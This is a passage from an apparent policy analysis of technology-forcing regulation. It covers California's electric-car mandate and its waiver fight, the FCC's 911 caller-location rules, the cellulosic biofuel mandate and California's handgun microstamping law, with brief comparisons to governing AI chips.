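Suppose a large company sells 100,000 cars a year under a 2 percent requirement, and each electric car earns one credit. The company needs 2,000 credits. If it would lose $9,000 on every electric car it built, complying would cost $18 million. A small company that specializes in electric cars loses only $1,000 on each. The large company buys 2,000 credits from it at $3,000 apiece, for a total of $6 million. The small company now makes $2,000 per car instead of losing $1,000, and California still gets 2,000 electric cars. Nobody would pay more than $5,000 for a credit,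 because that is the fine for each missing one.

Later versions gave some cars more than one credit, so the headline percentages overstated how many cars the law required. From 2018 an electric car earned credits by this formula, up to a maximum of four:

Credits = 0.5 + (range in miles ÷ 100)

A car with a 200-mile range earned 2.5 credits. In 2025 the requirement was 22 credits for every 100 cars sold, so a company that sold 100,000 cars needed 22,000 credits. It could earn them by selling 8,800 of the 200-mile cars, or about 9 percent of its sales.

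### What brought about electric cars

Cogan (2022), in *History Proves the Value of California's ZEV Mandate*, argues that momentum from the early 1990s led to today's electric cars. Nearly two decades passed between the mandate's first target and large sales of electric cars, so the order of events is weak evidence that the mandate caused them. Some of the steps between the mandate and those sales are better supported.

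California's mandate may have encouraged battery research. In 1991, a few months after the state adopted the rule, the three Detroit carmakers formed a joint battery research program with the federal government. The program worked on the nickel-metal hydride batteries that later went into some EV1s. The case that the mandate encouraged hybrids is weaker, because Toyota had been selling the Prius in Japan since 1997, several years before California gave hybrids credit.

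Legal Planet (2024) credits California's regulations with helping to create a market for companies like Tesla. In early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million. It would have lost money without the roughly $68 million it earned that quarter from selling zero-emission credits. Established carmakers bought such credits instead of building enough zero-emission cars themselves, which helped fund a new competitor.

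But the battery that made those cars possible came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and Tesla built its first car, the Roadster, around thousands of small cells like those in laptops. California had not required anyone to develop that battery. When Tesla's founders started the company in 2003, the board was steering carmakers toward hydrogen.

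Subsidies also played a large part. American buyers could get a federal tax credit of up to $7,500, and Tesla received a federal loan of $465 million in 2010. China subsidized both buyers and manufacturers, and its battery companies grew large enough to drive prices down worldwide. China's contribution is hard to separate from California's influence, because the Chinese quota for electric cars, adopted in 2017, borrowed heavily from California's credit system.

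Recent sales show how hard it is to separate the effect of the mandate from that of the subsidies. In 2024 a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrids, far more than the rule required, so most of those sales had some cause other than the quota. Congress blocked California's stricter rule in June 2025, and the federal tax credit ended that September. The state's electric share fell from a record 29 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were rushing to claim the credit, to 19 percent a year later. The loss of the subsidy probably caused more of the drop than the loss of the rule, but carmakers also had less reason to discount electric cars once they no longer faced a 35 percent target.

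The gap between California and the rest of the country is weaker evidence of the mandate's effect than it seems, because the state also has expensive gasoline, many public chargers and its own subsidies. The Governor of California's *Governor Gavin Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's EV future* (2026) describes instant rebates of up to $3,500 for first-time buyers, from a $135.5 million fund that carmakers are matching.

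Counting patents, as Lee and colleagues did for exhaust controls, is also unlikely to settle the matter, because much of the important battery research took place at electronics companies that California did not regulate. Collantes and Sperling had access to the people who made the rule, but they studied how the board adopted it, not what it achieved.

The mandate can most plausibly be credited with keeping some engineers working on electric cars in the 1990s and giving Tesla money when the company needed it. The case for crediting it with the battery is much weaker. People who credit the mandate for better batteries and people who credit the electronics industry also disagree less than they seem to, since the board's staff predicted in 1990 that both would improve batteries.

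### The fight over California's waiver

Federal law bars states from setting their own exhaust standards for new cars, but since 1967 California alone has been able to ask the federal government for a waiver to enforce stricter ones. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that the state was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective of health as federal ones, that the state doesn't need the standards, or that they conflict with the Clean Air Act's requirement to allow enough time to develop the technology.

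The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one, according to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (US District Court for the District of Columbia). Other states may copy California's standards, and by 2025, 17 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted some of them. States following the standards accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations, so losing a waiver affects much more than California's market.

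In February 2025 the EPA sent three of the waivers, including the one for Advanced Clean Cars II, to Congress as "rules" under the Congressional Review Act. This law lets Congress repeal a recent federal regulation quickly, with a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. General Motors, whose prototype had inspired the 1990 mandate, was among the carmakers that lobbied for relief. President Trump signed the repeals on June 12, 2025.

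California and ten other states sued the same day (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). They argue that a waiver is not a rule, so Congress could not use this procedure. The government replied that "California lost a vote in Congress" (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers*, 2025). At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that the states' argument was legally untested but also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*, 2026).

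The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and another two in July. Some covered standards that carmakers already meet. In *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)*, a post for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Reichmuth (2026) argues that the EPA targeted these older standards because California could fall back on them if it lost the newer ones.

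This time California got a court order. On September 2, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the EPA had probably acted unlawfully in sending the four June waivers to Congress, and she told it to restore the earlier position. The EPA had stated in the waivers that they were not rules, and she found that it could not call them rules to Congress while denying in court that it had changed anything. The administration appealed on September 15, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*.

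By November the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the 2026 repeals, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). Senior Republican senators had asked the appeals court to overturn Howell's decision, and the states' case against the 2025 repeals was still pending. In late 2026, California therefore could not enforce its 2035 target but still had its older standards.

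The 35 percent target for 2026 would have been hard to meet in any case. The zero-emission share of sales in the third quarter was little more than half that, although saved credits and other allowances could have covered some of the gap.

### What would count as success

The mandate failed to produce electric cars on its own timetable, but it helped reduce smog, which was the board's goal in 1990. Gasoline cars became much cleaner than the board's staff had thought possible, partly because the board later gave carmakers credit for the cleanest ones.

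Today's supporters usually judge the mandate instead by the arrival of electric cars as a way to limit climate change. Global warming was a minor concern when the board adopted the rule, so they are crediting regulators with a benefit the rule wasn't aimed at. The benefit is still real if the mandate brought electric cars to market sooner. A fair assessment would compare the year electric cars became common with the year they would have become common without the mandate, which nobody knows. If the mandate brought that date forward by even a few years, the benefit could be large, but it would have to be weighed against what carmakers spent on cars that few people wanted in the 1990s.

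A delay would matter more for AI chips, because a safeguard that arrived 18 years late could come after the period when a few allied countries are able to impose it.

### The five questions

1. **Did a prototype exist?** Yes. The Impact was quick and could go far enough for commuting, but nobody had shown that its batteries would last or that enough people would buy it.
2. **Could the regulator measure success?** Yes, by counting cars sold. The credits made the count harder to interpret, because one car could earn several credits.
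3. **Did those who had to comply gain from failure?** Most large carmakers gained from delay. So did oil companies, whose trade associations joined the 2026 case on the EPA's side because the rules reduce demand for fuel. Battery companies and Tesla gained from enforcement.
4. **Who would try to defeat the mechanism?** Carmakers and oil companies fought the rule openly, through lobbying and lawsuits. They had little chance to cheat on the technology, because a car with no exhaust pipe has no emissions to hide.
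5. **What happened when the deadline was missed?** The board changed the rule before the main deadlines arrived, first by dropping targets and then by accepting other kinds of car. It kept some version of the mandate in place, and raised the requirements again once batteries had improved.

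## Locating mobile phones in emergency calls

In 1996 the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ordered mobile phone companies to locate people who call 911. By October 2001 they had to place a caller within 125 meters in 67 percent of cases. Mobile networks could not do this when the order came out. The largest carriers missed the deadline, but a phone that could be located more than twice as accurately as the order required went on sale that week. The FCC has since made the rules much stricter, and the hardest remaining problem is finding someone inside a tall building.

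### Why the FCC did not wait

When someone dials 911 from a landline, the emergency call center can look up the address in the phone company's records. A mobile phone has no fixed address, and callers may be lost, injured or unable to speak. According to the FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1996), Americans made almost 18 million mobile calls to 911 and similar numbers in 1994. In one survey, 62 percent of mobile phone users gave safety and security as their main reason for buying a phone.

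Carriers supported the goal but called location systems "unproven," because nobody had standardized, manufactured or field-tested them. They wanted voluntary cooperation, an advisory committee or a pace set by the market. Makers of location equipment replied that it already existed or could be ready in time. Estimates of the total cost ranged from $510 million to $7.5 billion.

In February 1996, CTIA, the carriers' main trade association, accepted a five-year schedule in an agreement with three public safety organizations. Some carriers still called the deadlines unachievable, but the FCC took the agreement as confirmation that the target was technically and economically feasible. This was a milder kind of technology forcing than the 1970 exhaust limits because, although the technology was not ready, the industry's own association had agreed that it could be within five years.

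The order first gave carriers 18 months to start passing on the caller's number and the location of the cell tower that received the call. Carriers had to provide the caller's latitude and longitude later, in what the FCC called Phase II. The FCC had also proposed requiring the caller's altitude, but dropped the idea because it would be hard to achieve in five years and would help little outside downtown areas.

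A carrier had to comply only if the local call center asked for location information and could use it, and if there was a way to pay for the work. The FCC could order carriers to act, but it relied on state and local governments to buy new equipment for their call centers. A few centers still could not receive a caller's coordinates in 2025.

The order also left some doubt about how to treat large errors, which matter a great deal to rescuers. It required accuracy of 125 meters in 67 percent of cases, but it also required carriers to calculate accuracy by root mean square, which means squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose four calls have errors of 50, 50, 50 and 500 meters. Three of the four are within 125 meters, more than the required 67 percent, but the root mean square is about 254 meters.

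### Cell towers or satellites

Carriers had two main ways to find a phone. APCO International, an association of emergency communications officials, calls them "network-based" and "handset-based."

A network-based system can compare when a phone's signal reaches several cell towers. The signal travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, so if it reaches tower A one microsecond before tower B, the phone is about 300 meters closer to A. That places the phone somewhere along a curve. A third tower gives a second curve, and the phone is where the two cross. This works with any phone because, as the FCC explains, carriers add equipment or software only to their networks. It works badly where towers are scarce, and rural carriers warned in 1996 that many of their systems could not locate phones this way at all.

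In a handset-based system, the phone usually contains a receiver for GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The receiver times signals from several satellites to calculate its position. GPS is generally more accurate than timing between towers, but it works poorly indoors and under thick trees, and customers need new phones to use it.

The 1996 order was a performance standard, so carriers could in principle use either method. But it required them to locate all 911 callers in an area from a fixed date, and the FCC later acknowledged that this ruled out handset-based systems because customers replace their phones gradually. The FCC (1999) revised the rule to let carriers phase in new phones, and it set separate targets for the two methods.

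| Rule | Accuracy required |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 125 meters for 67% of calls |
| 1999, network-based | 100 meters for 67% and 300 meters for 95% |
| 1999, handset-based | 50 meters for 67% and 150 meters for 95% |
| 2015, any method | 50 meters or a usable address, for 40% of calls within two years and 80% within six |
| 2019, height | Within 3 meters, up or down, for 80% of calls from capable phones |

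The limits for 95 percent of calls addressed the worst errors more clearly than the 1996 formula had. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported that Verizon and Sprint Nextel chose GPS phones, while other carriers chose to locate callers using cell towers.

### The missed deadline

The FCC knew its schedule was aggressive, because engineers still needed to make advances. In 2000 the FCC kept the October 2001 date for Phase II but gave carriers another seven months to start distributing phones that could report their location.

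The largest carriers still weren't ready. On October 2, 2001, the day after the deadline, the commission ruled on their requests for more time. The FCC's *Request for Waiver by AT&T Wireless Services, Inc* (2001) approved AT&T's plan with conditions, and the FCC's *Request for Waiver by Cingular Wireless LLC* (2001) approved part of Cingular's. The commission also referred some matters for enforcement. A waiver tied to a company's own plan gives the company more time without removing its duty to comply, and the regulator can check its progress against what it promised.

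Sprint sold its first location-capable phone that Monday. A statement that the FCC (2001) issued with the waivers called it a solution "not even contemplated" in the 1996 order, with more than twice the accuracy the commission had thought possible then. If the FCC had required timing between towers in 1996, or had never changed the deadline for phones, Sprint would have had little reason to build the phone to locate emergency calls. The performance standard gave carriers a real choice of technology only after the FCC noticed that its timetable had in practice ruled out using phones.

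### Accurate on average

For years, carriers could meet the location targets while failing callers in particular places. According to Urgent Communications' *FCC sets E911 deadlines*, they measured accuracy across a whole state or region, which hid areas where the location data was "almost worthless" to rescuers.

Suppose a state has 900 emergency calls from a city and 100 from a mountain county. If the carrier locates 75 percent of the city callers and 10 percent of the mountain callers within 50 meters, it has located 685 of the 1,000 callers, or 68.5 percent. The carrier passes the 67 percent test even though it failed to locate 90 of the 100 mountain callers within 50 meters.

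In 2010 the FCC required carriers to meet the standards in each county or each call center's area, with up to eight years to reach the final targets. According to APCO International's *FCC Accuracy Requirements for Wireless Carriers*, carriers using handset-based systems could exclude up to 15 percent of counties because of heavy forest. Those using network-based systems could exclude places where triangulation was technically impossible. The 2010 rules also reduced the share of calls covered by the outer limit from 95 to 90 percent. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service*, the FCC later decided to phase out the looser network-based standard, at a time when 69 percent of 911 calls came from mobile phones.

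### Finding the right floor

By 2014 most mobile calls came from indoors, where GPS is weakest. In 2015 the FCC adopted rules based largely on another agreement between carriers and public safety groups. Carriers could supply either coordinates accurate to within 50 meters or a "dispatchable location," meaning a street address plus details such as an apartment number.

The FCC estimated that locating callers more accurately could save about 10,120 lives a year. *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) traces this figure to a study of emergencies around Salt Lake City in 2001, which linked faster ambulance responses to fewer deaths. The figure was a forecast, and in 2025 the commission was still asking for evidence of the actual benefits.

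Carriers planned to produce dispatchable locations from a national database of Wi-Fi hotspots and other indoor equipment with known addresses. They abandoned the database in 2020, citing trouble with testing and a lack of participation by other companies. It depended on firms that had no duty to contribute, such as cable companies, which regarded the locations of their customers' Wi-Fi equipment as commercially sensitive.

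Height proved easier to estimate. A phone can do it from air pressure, which falls as the phone goes up. In an independent test program that the industry had set up under the 2015 rules, a system from NextNav was within 1.8 meters on 80 percent of test calls, and one from Polaris was within 4.8 meters, according to RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?*

In 2018 CTIA proposed a vertical accuracy standard of plus or minus 5 meters for 80 percent of calls, a range of about three floors. In 2019 the FCC chose plus or minus 3 meters, a range of about two floors. It gave the national carriers until April 2021 to cover the 25 largest markets and until April 2023 to cover the top 50. The NextNav result made this a fairly safe demand, although CTIA wanted further tests.

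In 2020 AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon asked for a weaker vertical location standard or more time to meet it. The FCC refused and extended the requirement nationwide by April 2025. In February 2021 the three carriers requested waivers, partly because the pandemic had stopped indoor testing. After an investigation, each settled for $100,000, agreed to start sending height information immediately and got until April 2022 to meet the standard. Dish paid the same amount in 2024 for launching service in large cities without vertical location. These payments are trivial for a national carrier, so the new deadlines and required tests probably mattered more.

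### Passing the test without helping the rescuer

The three carriers certified in June 2022 that they had met the 3-meter standard. They relied on tests of Google's and Apple's emergency location software. CTIA reported that the two together had met the target for at least 80 percent of calls, but the detailed results are confidential.

The carriers had again averaged their results, as an industry standard allowed. They weighted the results by where people make 911 calls. Most calls come from suburbs, so dense city centers, where height matters most, counted for less. The FCC questions whether the combined figure reflects how well the technology works in practice, though it does not accuse the carriers of breaking the rules.

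Many call centers also can't use the height they receive. The rules require height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface, rather than height above the ground. If a phone is 50 meters above the ellipsoid and the street is 20 meters above it, the caller is 30 meters up, or around the tenth floor. That calculation requires the height of the street, and APCO says few call centers have the resources to use the raw figure. Even if the floor is correct, a horizontal error of 50 meters can place the caller in the wrong building.

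Dispatchable location, which public safety groups prefer, is still rare. Carriers have had to supply it since January 2022, but only when technically feasible. In 2023 and part of 2024, they supplied it for about 0.9 percent of mobile 911 calls.

In March 2025 the FCC proposed that each location technology pass testing separately in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. Under the proposal, carriers would have to report a caller's height above the ground, and public safety groups could see the detailed test results and challenge them. The rules already in force gave smaller carriers until April 2026 to provide vertical location throughout their networks. In 2026 the FCC found that T-Mobile met the agency's conditions for using Galileo, the European satellite system, to locate 911 callers. The additional satellites should help most where buildings block part of the sky.

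### Why the technology arrived

People who call 911 nearly always want rescuers to find them, whereas someone holding a smuggled AI chip would want to hide its location. Engineers working on emergency calls could therefore concentrate on weak and reflected signals, and didn't have to worry about users faking their position. They could also measure their progress easily by placing a call from a known spot and comparing the reported position with the real one.

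Locating phones also had commercial value. Equipment makers told the FCC in 1996 that new revenue might offset their costs, and phone companies later found many uses for location data, from maps to finding a lost phone. Apple and Google now combine GPS with Wi-Fi signals and data from other sensors in the phone. Carriers used this approach for 17 percent of mobile 911 calls in 2017 and about 80 percent in 2022.

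The FCC's location rules apply to carriers rather than to Apple and Google, so the mandate accounts for only part of these improvements. Its effect is clearest in 2001, when Sprint began selling a GPS phone just as the deadline arrived, years before smartphone maps gave most customers a reason to want one. Apple introduced its emergency location system in 2015, the year the FCC adopted the indoor rules, but it already had commercial reasons to improve location accuracy.

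### The five questions

1. **Did a prototype exist?** Yes. Companies had run trials of location systems before the 1996 order, though not across whole networks. For height, at least one system had beaten the standard in tests before the FCC adopted it.
2. **Could the regulator measure success?** Yes, in meters. But the result depended on which calls carriers averaged together, and the FCC had to confront that problem twice.
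3. **Did those who had to comply gain from failure?** Carriers saved money by waiting, although the 1996 order did not bind them until there was a way to recover their costs. Makers of location equipment gained from a strict rule and gave the FCC a second opinion on what was possible.
4. **Who would try to defeat the mechanism?** Almost nobody. Carriers worried in 1996 about hoax calls from phones that could not be traced, but a hoaxer who hides does not make anyone else harder to find.
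5. **What happened when the deadline was missed?** The FCC approved new schedules for individual companies and later settled with carriers for small sums. It kept the basic duty in place and eventually extended it to callers indoors and on upper floors.

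## The cellulosic biofuel mandate

In 2007 Congress ordered American fuel suppliers to use 16 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel a year by 2022. This fuel comes from stalks, grass, wood and other fibrous plant material rather than from grain. Producers supplied the equivalent of less than 700 million gallons in 2022, and nearly all of it was gas from landfills and other waste, not the liquid fuel supporters had expected. In the first years, the EPA required refiners to buy fuel that nobody had made. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the agency could not set its forecasts high to encourage the industry.

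### Targets and output

The mandate is part of the Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007 to cut greenhouse gas emissions and oil imports. Suppliers could meet most of the early requirements with corn ethanol, which the industry already knew how to make. The cellulosic part was technology-forcing because in 2007 there was "no commercial-scale production at all," as Judge Stephen Williams (2013) wrote in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*. To qualify, a fuel had to be made from cellulose, hemicellulose or lignin, the main materials in plant cell walls, and produce at least 60 percent less greenhouse gas over its life cycle than petroleum fuel.

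The table gives volumes in millions of gallons. Most are in ethanol-equivalent gallons. An ethanol-equivalent gallon is the amount of a fuel that holds as much energy as a gallon of ethanol.

| Year | Target in the 2007 law | EPA's requirement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 8.7, struck down | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
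| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 252 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 413 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 568 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |
| 2023 | None | 840 | 774 |
| 2024 | None | 1,090, cut to 1,010 | 1,013 |
| 2025 | None | 1,380, cut to 1,210 | About 1,210 |

The output figures for 2013 to 2024 come from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*. The EPA set the 2014 requirement in December 2015, according to GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2016), a review by the office that audits federal programs for Congress. The perfect match between requirement and output in 2014 is therefore not a sign of good forecasting.

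### Why the fuel did not arrive

Engineers could already make ethanol from cellulose in pilot plants, but not cheaply enough to compete with gasoline. Corn is much easier to work with because it is about 70 percent starch, which the crop stores as food and can break down quickly. Two enzymes turn the starch into glucose, and yeast ferments the glucose into ethanol.

Cellulose also consists of glucose, but its job is to hold the plant up, so it resists breaking down. The National Research Council's *Barriers to Achieving RFS2* (2011) describes the extra work a refinery has to do:

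1. It uses heat, acid or other chemicals to loosen the lignin, a tough material that shields the cellulose.
2. It neutralizes the chemicals and removes by-products that would poison the enzymes and microbes.
3. It adds three or more enzymes to break the cellulose into glucose.
4. It ferments the glucose with yeast.

Wood is only about 40 percent cellulose. Another 30 percent is hemicellulose, which breaks down into several sugars and needs its own treatment, enzymes and microbes. A cow can digest both, but it uses dozens of species of microbes and takes several days.

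Scaling up takes time because many problems appear only when engineers build a larger plant. Corn ethanol producers needed about 25 years to cut conversion costs by 40 to 50 percent, but Congress allowed only three years between passing the law and the first 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel. Stalks and grass are also bulky, and a refinery that runs all year has to store a seasonal harvest without letting it rot.

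The Council estimated that the country would need 200 to 350 new refineries, costing at least $50 billion in total. Even that may have been low. A 2009 estimate put the cost of a refinery at $3.50 per gallon of annual capacity, but a national laboratory's 2010 estimate works out to $7.60 to $10. At $7.60, enough refineries to make 16 billion gallons a year would cost more than $120 billion.

Investors also had to bet on the price of oil. The National Research Council's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2011) estimated that with oil at $111 a barrel and no subsidy, a Midwestern farmer would need $133 for a dry ton of switchgrass, a tall prairie grass, but a refinery could pay only $26. Since a ton yields about 70 gallons of ethanol, the gap came to roughly $1.50 a gallon. Wheat straw had the smallest gap of the materials it studied, at $0.70 a gallon. For several of the materials, oil would have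 to reach $191 a barrel to close the gap. The Council concluded that the country was unlikely to meet the 2022 target without a major innovation or a change in policy.

A biofuel industry representative called the finding about $111 oil "simply false" and cited more favorable estimates from a government laboratory, according to Biofuels Digest's *National Research Council report says RFS biofuels targets out of reach*. The output figures have since supported the Council. Congress had also expected American dependence on foreign oil to keep growing and, as the EPA (2025) points out, did not foresee the domestic shale oil boom. The agency cites a forecast of oil prices of only $78 to $81 a barrel for 2026 to 2030.

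When GAO interviewed 24 experts for its 2016 review, several thought the necessary investment was unlikely, and many blamed uncertainty about the program's future. Even cheap cellulosic ethanol would have been hard to sell, because most gasoline contains no more than 10 percent ethanol and corn ethanol had nearly filled that share by 2011.

### Paying for fuel that did not exist

Producers receive a numbered credit for each ethanol-equivalent gallon they make. Companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel must hand in credits in proportion to their volume, and can buy credits from one another.

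Congress included an unusual waiver for cellulosic fuel. Each November the EPA had to forecast the next year's output, and if the forecast was below the target in the law, the agency had to cut the requirement to match it. That is how 250 million gallons became 6.6 million for 2011. In any year when it made such a cut, the EPA also had to sell waiver credits, which refiners could hand in instead of buying the fuel. It set the price by this formula, with both dollar amounts adjusted for inflation:

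Waiver credit = $3.00 − wholesale price of a gallon of gasoline, with a minimum of $0.25

If gasoline costs $2.10 a gallon and cellulosic fuel costs $3.50, a refiner can buy a gallon of the cellulosic fuel, or buy a gallon of gasoline and a $0.90 waiver credit for $3.00 in total. The credits protected drivers from very expensive fuel, but they also gave refiners little reason to pay much more for cellulosic fuel than the price of gasoline plus a credit. The Council warned that this weakened the guaranteed market Congress had meant to offer investors.

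Refiners could not buy the required fuel in 2011 because producers made none. Waiver credits for 6.6 million gallons, at $0.90 each, would have cost refiners about $5.9 million, a small sum for the oil industry, but would have given them no fuel. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, complained of "phantom gallons," according to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013).

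### American Petroleum Institute v. EPA

The institute sued over the EPA's 2012 forecast of 8.65 million gallons. Producers had made none in the previous two years, and the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, had predicted 6.9 million. The EPA explained that it was balancing the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry."

In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the forecast because the EPA "did not take neutral aim at accuracy." Judge Williams reasoned that a "projected" volume means a prediction of what will happen. Congress had also told the EPA to base its figure on the statistics agency's estimate, and had created the waiver to protect refiners from having to buy more fuel than existed. The EPA argued that a refiner could carry a shortfall into the next year, but a refiner that did so in 2010 would have found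 no fuel in 2011 either.

The court rejected some of the institute's arguments. It held that the EPA could depart from the statistics agency's number and could use information from the owners of cellulosic plants if it treated their claims with caution. The EPA could also leave the broader requirement for advanced biofuels unchanged, because imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could make up for the missing cellulosic fuel.

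The plant owners' forecasts show that a regulator can be misled in either direction. The owners had predicted significant output for 2011 but produced nothing. They needed customers and investors, so they had reason to overstate what they could do, whereas carmakers had reason to understate it.

The ruling does not stop regulators from requiring technology that isn't ready. It interprets one provision of one law, and the court said its earlier test for predicted car technology still applied. Congress could have told the EPA to set ambitious requirements, but it had not, so the requirement refiners faced became limited to what was feasible. For 2013, the EPA required less than 1 million gallons, although the law's target was 1 billion.

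### Who could innovate and who paid

Williams also explained why the EPA's forecast was not technology-forcing in the usual sense. The agency pressured refiners, but the cellulosic producers had the expertise, the plants and the chance to profit. He summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Carmakers also depended on another industry for their catalysts, but they designed the engines and exhaust systems and could test and choose among competing catalysts.

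Williams may have exaggerated in writing that refiners could not even contribute to the growth of cellulosic fuel. Large oil companies employ chemical engineers and could have invested in the new plants. But the mandate gave them little reason to, because waiver credits cost the whole industry a few million dollars, far less than one new plant. The fuel's producers lost sales when they failed but paid no penalty.

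A chip mandate would have the same flaw if its penalties fell on cloud companies or resellers, since only the designer can change the chip or its firmware.

### How biogas filled the category

Output rose from less than 1 million gallons in 2013 to 140 million in 2015, mostly because the EPA approved biogas as a cellulosic fuel in 2014. Microbes produce this gas as they break down landfill waste, manure, sewage and food scraps. Companies clean it until it is interchangeable with natural gas and sell it for trucks and buses that run on compressed or liquefied gas. Biogas has supplied the vast majority of the category since its approval, according to the RNG Coalition (2025), which represents biogas producers. By 2022 it accounted for 99 percent of cellulosic credits, according to a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams.

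One could reasonably count this as a success. The law defined cellulosic fuel by its source and emissions and did not require it to be a liquid. In this respect the law resembled a performance standard, and biogas was an unexpected way to meet it, as GPS phones were under the emergency-call rules.

But unlike GPS phones, which solved the problem the FCC had set, biogas avoids the one Congress had asked the industry to solve. Landfill operators were already collecting gas before 2007, and microbes do the difficult chemistry slowly on their own. Biogas also does little to reduce oil imports if it replaces fossil gas in trucks that would have run on gas anyway. The mandate helped pay for wider use of an existing technology, which may have been worthwhile, but that is weak evidence that the law forced a new one. Even counting biogas, output in 2025 was less than 8 percent of the 2022 target.

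EPA now expects the number of natural gas vehicles, rather than the supply of biogas, to limit the cellulosic biofuel category. Its *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the rule for 2026 and 2027, reports that biogas production has been growing by 24 percent a year, but refiners can use the credits only for gas that vehicles burn.

The fuel closest to the original plan is ethanol made from corn kernel fiber in existing corn ethanol plants. Only about 1 percent of a participating plant's ethanol comes from the fiber, so a plant that makes 100 million gallons a year can count about 1 million as cellulosic. The EPA projects no other cellulosic fuel for 2026 or 2027, because no other producer has sustained production in the United States.

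### The rules since 2022

The 2007 law set volumes only through 2022. The EPA now chooses them and must aim for a level it does not expect to waive. It still set the requirements for 2023, 2024 and 2025 too high, partly because it based them on how much biogas companies could produce rather than how much vehicles could use.

Lowering a requirement retroactively to correct a forecast can make the mandate less credible. The EPA first proposed cutting the 2024 requirement from 1.09 billion credits to 880 million, then settled on 1.01 billion in June 2025, as Biodiesel Magazine reported in *EPA revises 2024 cellulosic RVO to 1.1 billion RINs*. The RNG Coalition objected that retroactive cuts cast doubt on whether any cellulosic requirement is binding. The EPA acknowledges that such cuts could discourage investment, but it made another in the 2026 rule, reducing the 2025 requirement from 1.38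 billion to 1.21 billion.

The EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the new requirements as 1.36 billion credits for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027. Refiners will not be able to buy waiver credits for those years unless the EPA cuts the requirements again. AFPM, their trade association, asked the D.C. Circuit to review the rule (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

### The five questions

1. **Did a prototype exist?** Yes, in pilot plants. Nobody had shown that a full-size refinery could make the fuel at a competitive price.
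2. **Could the regulator measure success?** Yes, by counting credits. Predicting the next year's output was much harder, and the size of the requirement depended on that prediction.
3. **Did those who had to comply gain from failure?** Refiners gained when low output led the EPA to reduce the requirement, but they lost money when output fell below the EPA's forecast. Cellulosic producers gained from success and had reason to exaggerate their progress.
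4. **Who would try to defeat the mechanism?** Refiners fought it openly, through lawsuits and petitions. GAO also describes fraud in the wider program by sellers who created credits for fuel that did not exist. The EPA left buyers to check whether credits were genuine, and a refiner that bought fake ones had to replace them.
5. **What happened when the deadline was missed?** The EPA cut the requirement every year and accepted biogas as a substitute. The targets in the law stayed far above what anyone produced until they ran out in 2022.

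## California's handgun microstamping law

In 2007 California passed a law requiring new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp an identifying code on every cartridge case they fire. The requirement took effect in 2013. Gun companies stopped introducing semiautomatic models in the state instead of building pistols that met it, and kept selling old ones, until a federal judge blocked the requirement in 2023. A replacement law could apply from 2028, but only if the state finds that suitable parts or pistols are on sale.

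### How microstamping works

A semiautomatic pistol ejects an empty cartridge case after each shot, and shooters often leave the cases behind. In microstamping, a laser engraves a code on the tip of the firing pin, the part that strikes the cartridge to fire it. The impact stamps the code into the primer, a soft metal cap at the cartridge's base. An investigator can read the code under a microscope, identify the gun and trace its first buyer through sales records.

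Forensic examiners already compare the accidental scratches that guns leave on cartridge cases, but to make a match they need the gun or an earlier case from it. Microstamping could identify a gun the police have never seen. It cannot show who fired the gun, and the code from a stolen pistol leads to the person it was stolen from. An owner can also remove the mark or replace the part that makes it. Supporters reply that many offenders will not bother to do either.

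### The 2007 law and the patent condition

Since 1999, California law has barred dealers from selling new handguns that are not on a state roster of approved models. The 2007 law required any semiautomatic pistol added to the roster to stamp its make, model and serial number on each cartridge case it fired, using codes in at least two places inside the gun. The requirement was due to start in 2010 if the state's Department of Justice certified that patents did not limit the technology to one manufacturer.

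One company held the patents and had promised a free license. A gun-rights group, the Calguns Foundation, paid a $555 fee to keep a patent from lapsing, which helped delay the law. The department issued its certification on May 17, 2013.

The certification dealt only with patents, as the state's lawyer later confirmed in court, according to the California Supreme Court's *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California* (2018). The law did not make anyone responsible for deciding whether the technology worked before the requirement took effect. It also had no equivalent of the one-year suspension that Congress allowed carmakers in 1970.

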